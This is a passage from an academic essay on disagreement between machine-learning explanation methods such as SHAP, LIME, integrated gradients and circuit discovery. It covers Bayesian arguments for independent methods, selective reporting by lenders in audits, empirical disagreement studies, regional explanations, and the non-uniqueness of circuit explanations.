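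A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose we think it equally likely that a feature does or doesn't affect a model's decision. Each method flags 80% of the features that affect the decision and 20% of those that don't. Let $H$ be the claim that the feature matters, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be positive results from two methods. If the methods are independent, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H)}.$$

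Here, "independent" means that once we know whether the feature matters, knowing one method's result doesn't help us predict the other's. The starting odds are 1 to 1, and each positive result multiplies them by $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

| Results | Odds that the feature matters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two positives, independent methods | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two positives, second method copies the first half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
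| Two positives, methods that always agree | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One positive and one negative, independent methods | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A second method also helps when it disagrees with the first, as in the last row. The disagreement puts the odds back to even, whereas someone who ran only the first method would be 80% confident. With these error rates, two independent methods disagree 32% of the time.

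The 80% and 20% are assumptions. Researchers can measure a method's error rates on models whose mechanisms they know, but the rates may differ on other models.

Stegenga and Menon also show that methods can rest on different materials or theories without being independent in the sense the calculation requires. Suppose each of two methods flags 60% of the features that matter and 40% of those that don't, so one positive result raises the probability that a feature matters from 50% to 60%. But both methods flag the same feature in 20% of cases where it matters and 30% of cases where it doesn't, perhaps because unusual inputs make both of them flag everything. Two positive results then lower the probability from 50% to 40%.

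### Which methods share assumptions

In the running example, Shapley values and integrated gradients give identical scores, and both change in the same way if we move the reference input from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$. Their agreement is not evidence that $(0, 0)$ is a suitable reference, because both methods depend on that choice.

Other methods share other assumptions. Occlusion and LIME can both replace features with zeros, which may create inputs unlike anything in the training data and mislead both methods in the same way. Two circuits built from the same sparse autoencoder depend on the same learned features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that researchers' choices affect how many features an autoencoder finds and how specific they are, and that there is no principled way to choose between the results. If a language model explains its answer twice in different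 words, the same training may have made both explanations plausible but unfaithful.

A better pair might be a test that changes the input and a test that switches off an internal component. Both still examine the same model, but a badly chosen replacement value for the input would affect only the first.

Some shared assumptions are harmless. Stegenga and Menon argue that two kinds of evidence can both rely on a well-established theory, such as wave optics, because an error in the theory is very unlikely to explain their agreement. By the same reasoning, two explanation methods can both use the chain rule to compute gradients. Shared assumptions are a problem when people have reason to doubt them, as they often do with reference inputs.

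### An objection to robustness

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that Levins was proposing a non-empirical form of confirmation. Deriving the same result from three models of a species involves no new observation of the species. If all three models are false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence.

One reply is that comparing models shows which assumptions a result depends on, so researchers know which ones to test. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, defends robustness in that field as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

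The objection is weaker against explanation methods when the claim is about the model they explain. Each method runs that model or computes something from its parameters, so each can provide new information about it.

The objection is much stronger when people use explanations to draw conclusions about the world. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on data that includes age and blood pressure but not smoking. An explanation might suggest that age causes a disease when the real cause is smoking. If five methods agreed about age, that would be good evidence that the model uses it, but not five pieces of evidence that age causes the disease, because all five examined the same model, trained on one dataset.

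### More methods, more false alarms

Suppose an auditor uses six independent methods to check whether a lending model relies on race, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the model doesn't rely on race, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%.$$

An auditor who treats any alarm as proof will wrongly accuse about one innocent lender in four. Requiring two alarms reduces that risk to about 3%, but can miss more real problems. If each method detects 30% of real problems, requiring a second alarm lowers the chance of catching a real problem from 88% to 58%.

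Agreement between methods is more informative when they are independent, but the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is also higher. Six methods that always agreed would together have the same 5% false-alarm rate as one method, but the other five would add no information.

Lenders can exploit the same arithmetic. Suppose the model does rely on race and each of the six methods has an 80% chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one method misses it is $1 - 0.8^6$, or about 74%. A lender who runs all six in private will usually have at least one result to publish that shows no reliance on race.

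Bordt and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem in what they call adversarial settings, where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has rejected a loan application has an incentive to give one that the applicant can't contest. The bank can choose the method, its settings and the reference data. In one of their toy examples, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

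*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) gives an example of how developers could report results selectively. Elangovan and Ting measured how much the highlighted regions of chest X-rays overlapped before and after further training of three image classifiers. InceptionV3 was the most stable with an attribution method called LayerCAM (0.777, against 0.699 for DenseNet201), but DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.690, against 0.643 for InceptionV3). The developers of InceptionV3 could publish only the LayerCAM result and claim to have the most stable explanations.

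Several explanations can also mislead people even when nobody is trying to deceive them. More information may make it harder to notice a model's mistakes, as it did in experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. People may also trust a decision more because it comes with several charts, even if the charts reveal little. Bordt and colleagues found that, on a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. They warn that explanations can make people wrongly believe that a decision was "justified" or "objective".

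### Deciding in advance

Supporters of side-by-side use can answer much of this by choosing the methods in advance, reporting every result and stating beforehand what each outcome would mean. Choosing in advance prevents a lender from searching for a favourable result, just as it does with a single method. Reporting every result lets readers see that only one of six tests raised an alarm. Stating what each outcome would mean prevents people from inventing an explanation for whatever they find.

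Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a neural network that scores loan applications relies on where applicants live. One test changes only the postcode. Another erases information about the applicant's neighbourhood from the network's internal activity. Before running either test, the auditor decides how large a change in the score will count, and writes down this table.

| Changing the postcode | Erasing neighbourhood information | Conclusion |
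|---|---|---|
| Score changes | Score changes | The network uses the postcode. |
| Score changes | No change | The network uses the postcode, but not through the information erased. |
| No change | Score changes | Other entries may reveal the neighbourhood, or the erasure may have damaged something else. Repeat it with unrelated information. |
| No change | No change | Neither test found an effect. Report how small an effect they could have detected. |

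The two middle rows show how separate findings can be useful even when they differ. An auditor who averaged the two effects could not tell these cases apart.

Elangovan and Ting would require researchers who make claims about the stability or faithfulness of explanations to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They would also have regulators record a medical device's attribution method before certifying it and require a new evaluation if the method changed. They recommend choosing models like DenseNet201, which was about equally stable under both methods. But both methods use gradients from the same layer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between less closely related methods would be.

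Fixing the methods doesn't prevent overload, but auditors can reduce it by giving an applicant only a short statement of the conclusion and giving a regulator everything. They can also say where each method is reliable. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between a simplified model's known similarities to its subject, its known differences, and the respects in which nobody is sure whether it matches. Reporting these with each finding would make readers less likely to mistake several narrow findings for approval of the whole model.

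A lender required to use a fixed list of methods can still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. Their predictions matched 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even when the predictions were the same. A lender could therefore choose between equally accurate models based on which explanations it preferred, and an examiner would find it hard to show that the choice was improper.

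For this reason, Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, using data she chooses. They accept that some of her tests may resemble explanation methods, but think it important that she designs and runs them herself. Their argument counts against letting the lender choose the methods, but it allows an independent examiner to use several. Individual applicants usually can't query the model in this way, so they would depend on someone else to examine it.

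## Whether methods that disagree are answering the same question

The three proposals for handling conflicting explanations rest on different assumptions about why methods conflict. Merging makes sense if the methods estimate the same quantity with some error. If they measure different quantities, users have to choose the one they need or keep several separate. The choice between proposals therefore depends on which kinds of disagreement people run into and how common each is.

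### What data scientists count as disagreement

The best-known evidence comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods like LIME and SHAP in their daily work at three US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 (88%) said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often found that methods disagreed. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so other data scientists may use fewer methods.

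The interviewees described four kinds of conflict:

- The methods pick out different top features. For 84% of interviewees, the top features (usually five to ten) were the most critical information in an explanation.
- The methods give a top feature opposite signs (76%).
- The methods put the top features in a different order (72%).
- The methods disagree about the order of two features the user cares about, such as salary and credit score (64%).

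All but one of the 25 people said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, but they still wanted the methods to agree on which features matter most. This expectation is doubtful because scores that measure different quantities can also rank features differently, as the gradient and Shapley values do in the running example.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the overlap between two explanations' top features. If $T_k(E)$ is the set of $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $E$, ignoring signs, then

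$$\text{feature agreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|T_k(E_a) \cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Three stricter measures count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank in both explanations (rank agreement), the same sign (sign agreement), or both (signed rank agreement). The other two compare how the explanations order any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation scores the similarity of the two orderings from −1 to 1, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

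In the running example, the gradient's scores are $(10, 8)$ and the Shapley values are $(10, 16)$. With $k = 2$, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, the maximum. Rank agreement, signed rank agreement and pairwise rank agreement are all 0, and rank correlation is −1. With $k = 1$, feature agreement also falls to 0.

The measures also have different chance levels. Krishna and colleagues often used the top five features on a dataset with seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 there. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. A feature agreement of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance.

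### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients on four datasets. They trained four kinds of model on the tabular data and used one network each for text and images.

| Data | Models | Agreement between methods |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records, 7 features | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | On the neural network, 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases |
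| German credit, 20 features | The same four kinds | Generally weaker than on COMPAS |
| News sentences | Recurrent neural network | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs | ResNet-18 | Rank correlation was 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP (image regions), but 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (pixels) |

Disagreement on the neural networks was similar to or stronger than on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the true explanation is harder to find for a more complex model, so methods are more likely to produce "differently false explanations".

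But some methods also disagreed on logistic regression, where this can't be the reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. As with a linear model, the gradient therefore ranks features by their weights, while gradient × input ranks them by weight times value. These rankings can differ even though both methods are exact.

The pattern on tabular data fits this account. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure slopes, consistently agreed with each other. So did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which multiply slopes by feature values. But each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each method in the second, which is the split between sensitivity and contribution in the running example. Sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores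 barely changed. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 subsets of the seven features, so its Shapley values were exact.

The split was less clear on the news sentences. The gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with roughly 25% expected by chance. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less on text than on photographs, although both work by removing parts of the input. The methods may still disagree because they answer different questions, but the distinction between sensitivity and contribution doesn't explain these results.

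### How people resolve the conflicts

In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS data to each of another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. When participants saw a disagreement, they either chose the explanation they would rely on or answered "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%.

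Their reasons fell into three main groups. In 33% of cases they thought one method was inherently better, for example because its theory was stronger or its paper more recent. In 32% they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours plausible explanations over ones that could reveal something unexpected about the model.

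None of these reasons refers to what the explanation is for. The study may have encouraged this, since participants had to say which explanation they would rely on without being given a decision to make, and the right answer arguably depends on the decision.

The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements between methods. It comes from the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking whichever method was easiest to implement, and five had no way to decide. The other two suggested measuring fidelity. The 86% is therefore 12 people out of 14, a small group on which to base a claim about the profession.

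The paper first appeared in 2022, so its interviews describe practice before then. None of its six models is a large language model. A newer survey suggests people still choose methods in much the same way. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents could give several answers. When choosing a method, 53% considered how easy it was to implement or how well documented it was, 47% its popularity, and 29% whether rigorous research supported it. Those who used feature attribution named 16 techniques, and 44% of all respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

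These results concern how people choose methods, so they don't change the 84% figure for how often people encounter disagreement between methods. But they make it likely that many users compare methods without knowing whether the methods measure the same thing.

### A protocol for diagnosing disagreement

Some researchers think much reported disagreement is only apparent. Elangovan and Ting attribute it to differences in what the methods are designed to compute, not to measurement noise. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if the plain gradient and KernelSHAP agreed, since the two methods compute different quantities. They propose a four-step check to run before reporting a real conflict.

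One of Krishna's interviewees gave a good test case: one explanation said that bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial, and another said that it counted against it. The interviewee called this "a clear disagreement". The protocol would proceed as follows:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way. If one explains the probability of denial and the other the probability of approval, opposite signs mean the same thing.
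2. Compare how the methods treat absent features and which reference input they use. Suppose the applicant has been bankrupt once, and each bankruptcy raises the risk score. Bankruptcy then raises this applicant's score relative to someone with none and lowers it relative to someone with three.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with many more samples. If bankruptcy has almost no effect, sampling error alone could give it either sign.
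4. If the methods still disagree, report a substantive conflict.

The definition of a feature can change a ranking by itself. Suppose one method gives a word a score of 6, and another splits that word into three fragments with scores of 2 each. A different word that scores 3 under both methods ranks below the whole word but above every fragment.

The choice of reference can matter even more. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues showing that changing the reference from zero to the average input can reverse the signs integrated gradients assigns to most features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) compares perturbation settings for detecting floods in radar images, and it also counts differences between settings of the same method as disagreement.

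The protocol would also help people read displays that put several explanations together. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) show LIME, two versions of SHAP and a summary of decision rules for the same random forest. The LIME and SHAP scores show how features affect predictions, whereas the rule summary counts how many rules mention a range of values. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that a high count doesn't imply a large effect. If a feature has a high count and a low score, both displays may be right.

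A weakness of this approach is that people can explain away almost any conflict between two methods by finding some setting on which the methods differ. Sarpong and Commey don't set a consistent limit on which settings count. Their general principle is that comparing two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a treatment of absent features, a distribution of disturbances and a path from the reference to the input. Their four-step protocol doesn't mention the path.

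This matters for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, where Shapley values give 170 and 46 and integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Both calculations are exact and use the same output, features and reference. The protocol would therefore classify the conflict as substantive, while the general principle would attribute it to the path.

Neither label helps a user much. The methods differ only in how they divide the 90 that requires both features, so reporting that amount separately would be more informative. Anyone who needs a single score per feature has to choose a rule for dividing it, and few users will have a question that determines which rule to use.

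### Finding regions where methods agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, try to remove disagreement by explaining different regions of the input space separately. They consider methods that measure a feature's effect by removing or adding features, and trace disagreement between these methods to how each one treats interactions between features and how it treats features that depend on each other in the data.

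They illustrate both with the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4.$$

Here $x_1$ averages zero, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and $x_4$ tends to be higher when $x_3$ is 1. When $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, a method that adds $x_1$ on its own, averaging over the other features, gives it a score of 0, because the effects for $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ cancel out. A method that starts with all the features and removes $x_1$ gives it a score of 6. The Shapley value is halfway between, at 3.

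In cases where $x_2 = 1$, the model contains the term $3x_1$, and all three methods give $x_1$ a score of 6. Where $x_2 = -1$, they all give −6. Splitting the cases by the value of $x_2$ removes the disagreement and shows that $x_1$ has opposite effects in the two regions.

The marginal and conditional versions disagree about $x_4$ because the features are dependent. When $x_4 = 1$, the marginal version gives it a score of 2. The conditional version gives it about 2.76, because it also accounts for $x_3$ then being more likely to be 1. If we look separately at cases with $x_3 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$, $x_4$ gives no further information about $x_3$, and the two versions agree.

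GRANITE finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step, it tries many ways of splitting the data on one feature, computes both explanations again within each part, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. For two explanations $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ of individual predictions, the disagreement in a region $\Omega$ is

$$R(\Omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega}\Bigl[\sum_i \ell\bigl(\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

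where $\ell$ can be the square or the absolute value. The tree stops splitting when it reaches a maximum depth or a region has too few cases, and it then removes splits that helped too little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals with three kinds of model. One useful split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on test data, as a range across the three models.

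| What the two methods treat differently | One level of splits | Three levels of splits |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions, for single predictions | 26–30% | 3–4% |
| Interactions, for importance across the data | 36–42% | 3–6% |
| Dependence, for single predictions | 36–37% | 11–16% |
| Dependence, for importance across the data | 21–26% | 2–5% |

Three levels of splits produce at most eight regions, few enough for a person to read. Herbinger and colleagues expect the method to work less well when effects change smoothly, because it may then need many regions. They have applied it only to tabular data.

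The methods agree partly because the question is narrower within each region. In the toy model, removing $x_2$ from the case where $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ originally gives $x_2$ a score of 6. Within the region where $x_2 = 1$, its score is 0 because it no longer varies. The information about $x_2$ is now in the region's description instead of the scores, so users need to see both.

GRANITE also leaves out the main conflict in the running example. The function $10x_1 + x_2^2$ has no interactions, so if its features are independent, the methods GRANITE compares already agree everywhere. The gradient still ranks the features differently from Shapley values, because it measures slopes. We therefore can't infer from the small percentages in the table how much of the disagreement in Krishna's interviews would disappear.

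### What an average of two answers means

Someone who ignored these distinctions might merge the two explanations in the running example after dividing each method's scores by their total to put both on the same scale.

| Explanation | Share for $x_1$ | Share for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Shapley values | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The mean measures neither sensitivity nor contribution. It ranks $x_2$ first, which is wrong for someone who wants to raise the output with a small change, and it understates the 62% of the output that came from $x_2$. Scaling also doesn't remove the dependence on units, since the mean becomes $(0.69, 0.31)$ when $x_2$ is measured in centimetres.

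Averaging works much better when the disagreement comes from sampling. Suppose two people estimate the Shapley values of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, each using one random order. One adds $x_1$ first and gets $(125, 91)$. The other adds $x_2$ first and gets $(215, 1)$. The mean of their results is $(170, 46)$, which is exactly right. Both could have picked the same order, and then the mean would have been wrong, but the average of many such runs approaches the true values.

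### Which proposal each kind of disagreement supports

| Why the explanations differ | What to do |
|---|---|
| Sampling error in estimates of the same quantity | Average the runs, or use more samples |
| Different quantities, such as sensitivity and contribution | Choose the one the decision requires, or report both with labels |
| Different references or treatments of absent features | Choose by purpose and state the choice |
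| Different ways of dividing a joint effect | Report the joint effect separately, or fix a rule in advance |
| A method that doesn't depend on what the model learned | Leave it out |

Disagreement caused by estimation error favours merging the methods. If the methods answer different questions, an applicant who wants to know what to change next needs one well-chosen method, while an auditor with several questions can use several methods side by side. Defenders of merging can reply that Decker and colleagues' optimized weights give the merged explanation a definite target. But choosing that target means choosing a question, which is much of what supporters of a single method want.

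Guided backpropagation may belong in the last row of the table. According to Sarpong and Commey, Adebayo and colleagues found that it fails the test that randomizes a network's parameters, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients pass. Averaging such a method with others could make the result worse, and showing it beside them could suggest a conflict about the model where none exists.

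### How to measure the share of each kind

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the disagreement that practitioners meet belongs in each row. Researchers could start with sampling error. Let $a$ and $b$ be the scores that two methods would give a feature with unlimited samples, and $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ the scores they give in practice. If the sampling errors are independent and average zero, then

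$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat a - \hat b)^2\bigr] = (a - b)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat a) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat b).$$

Running each method many times on the same prediction gives the two variances. For example, if the average squared difference is 0.10 and the variances are 0.02 and 0.01, sampling error accounts for 30% of the disagreement.

The researchers would then make the methods more alike, one setting at a time. They could match the output and the features, then the reference, then the treatment of absent features, and record how much disagreement each change removed. The amount credited to each change may depend on the order, the same problem that Shapley values address for features, so it would make sense to average the results over several orders. Any remaining disagreement would come from differences in the quantity measured, differences in how the methods divide joint effects, or faults in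 a method. Including models with known mechanisms would help separate the faults from the other two causes.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a 2026 study of models that make the same predictions, offers a small precedent for checking whether disagreement comes from estimation noise. The researchers ran TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for decision-tree models, ten times on the same input. The scores had zero variance across runs, compared with 0.145 across models, so they concluded that the disagreement came from the models and not from noise. But TreeSHAP involves no random sampling, and repeated runs could not have revealed any other kind of error. The study also compared models, so researchers would have to adapt its design to compare methods.

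The cases should come from practitioners' own work, with the settings they originally used. Krishna and colleagues ran their methods with enough samples to remove most sampling error, but people who use a library's default settings may see much more. The researchers should also ask each practitioner what decision the explanation was for. Otherwise, they could show that two methods measure different things, but not which one the practitioner needed.

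## Whether a model has one correct explanation

People can disagree about an explanation even after agreeing on the question. Two researchers might ask which steps a network follows, apply the same criteria, and find different accounts that both meet them. Choosing a better method can't settle the disagreement, because their criteria don't favour either account.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and assumptions allow only one value for it. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't identify them, since 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. Hearing the total again wouldn't help, but learning the difference between them would. Méloux and colleagues similarly call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria.

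Many explanations have only one correct answer. For example, the gradient of $10x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(1, 4)$ can only be $(10, 8)$. Uniqueness is mainly a problem for claims about how a network computes its output.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers, and most learned a single logic function such as exclusive-or. The researchers tested two common strategies:

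- Circuit first. Find a circuit that gives the right output on its own for every test case. Then label each neuron in it with a logic gate, such as "and", that fits the neuron's activity.
- Algorithm first. Start with a formula for the function and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, copy a neuron's activity from one input into a run on another input. The output has to change exactly as the formula predicts, for every pair of inputs.

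In one exclusive-or network with three neurons per hidden layer, the first strategy found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid labellings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second strategy, tried with only two formulas on this network, found 159 perfect ways to locate them in it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation.

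The ambiguity comes from having to divide a neuron's activity into "on" and "off" before we can label it with a logic gate. In another of their networks, one neuron was most active when neither input was on, less active when one was, and least active when both were. If we count the middle level as "on", the neuron detects "not both". If we count it as "off", the neuron detects "neither". Each reading fits into a complete account of how the network computes exclusive-or.

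The neuron could also be described as tracking how many inputs are on, which covers both readings. Méloux and colleagues considered only logic gates, which excluded this description. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from the kind of explanation they were looking for.

Some of their explanations also seem to be the same explanation in two notations. In the same network, they counted "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" as separate algorithms, although both formulas used the same neurons with the meanings of on and off reversed. The counts therefore overstate how many explanations differ in substance. Some real ambiguity remains, however, because two different neurons each passed the test for detecting whether any input was on.

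Training the networks more precisely barely reduced the ambiguity. Training them on several functions at once reduced it more, up to about four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can repeat the full count on a large language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale needs to show why.

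### Replies to non-uniqueness

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one, as long as it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable when the tests cover everything the user plans to do. But explanations that give the same predictions on every test so far may differ on the next one, such as how the model behaves after further training.

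Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in these experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss a quite different explanation because it uses one extra neuron. They are more hopeful about stricter causal criteria, which would require a justification for the parts an explanation leaves out. They also mention a framework by Vilas and colleagues, in which an explanation becomes trustworthy by passing several different kinds of test.

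We could also accept that some questions have no single answer. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists can use whichever is more convenient, which suggests that people can accept several explanations if they know that the predictions match.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many tests at once, so they could expect some false positives.

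*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods have a similar problem. Its simplest demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with all its parameters set at random. A probe trained on this network's activity could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The probe succeeded because information about a review's words survives the random layers, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network had learned about sentiment.

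The paper therefore compares a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ its score on random network $b$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $B$ is the number of random networks. If 3 out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p$ is $4/101$, or about 0.04.

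| What the probe predicted | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Better | Significantly better only at middle layers |
| Locations of named places, from Pythia-160m, a small language model | Much better | Significantly better by the final layers |

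For the place names, the random networks kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. A probe on these embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, which means that much of the map the network seemed to build was already in the embeddings.

Other kinds of methods have failed similar tests. The paper cites Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders produced apparently interpretable features in random language models. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These explanations are less clearly false alarms, because there is a computation to explain even though the networks did not learn it.

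*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of a poll. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The average error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\bigr].$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen distribution $\mu$, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation implies, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest average error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

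The framework separates problems that need different remedies. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't help if every allowed explanation fits badly or if several fit equally well. Comparison with random networks mostly addresses a fourth problem, measuring one thing and claiming another. The framework requires researchers to disclose which questions they chose, but it doesn't stop them from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation.

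### Whether two auditors would agree

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied what non-uniqueness could mean for an audit by asking whether two competent analysts would report the same thing if they examined the same model with the same tool but chose different reasonable settings. The study is a single-author preprint that covers one small language model, GPT-2 small, and one task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

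Mahale varied seven settings of a tool for finding circuits, such as how it switches off parts of the model and how it scores a circuit. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. The tool crashed every time it used one of its documented search objectives, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit met the study's threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced one that did.

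A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). The "flip rate" is the share of pairs of settings that led to different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of settings that led to statement $c$ and $N$ is the total. If six analysts out of ten reported early layers and four reported late ones, $F$ would be $48/90$, or 53%.

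Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1% of settings) described a distributed circuit mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit mostly in late layers. Mahale considers these contradictory, but they may not be, because a small circuit in late layers could be part of a large circuit that lies mostly in early ones. The results that control for size are therefore more informative.

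| What Mahale controlled for | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The scoring metric, the most influential setting | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out, and only circuits of equal size compared | 27.1% |

The last row is the strongest evidence of a problem, because two analysts with circuits of the same size would still disagree more than a quarter of the time about which layers matter most.

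The circuits do carry some information about the model. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, using the full statement, the flip rate was 27.5% for the circuits the tool found and 42.3% for random ones. But with 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits were more stable, because they included parts from almost everywhere and nearly always led to the same statement.

The circuits were not interchangeable forms of the same mechanism. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections, but differences in size could account for some of the low overlap. Even if a circuit with 10 connections lay entirely inside one with 10,000, the overlap would be only 0.1%. Mahale therefore also checked whether the circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015.

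That result is less worrying if some of the disagreement comes from inaccurate circuits, which it may. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across circuit sizes, and a third of the circuits had only 10 connections. If accuracy means scoring the right name above the wrong one, 51% is close to guessing, and a careful auditor would reject such a circuit. It is unclear how much disagreement would remain if only circuits above a minimum accuracy were counted.

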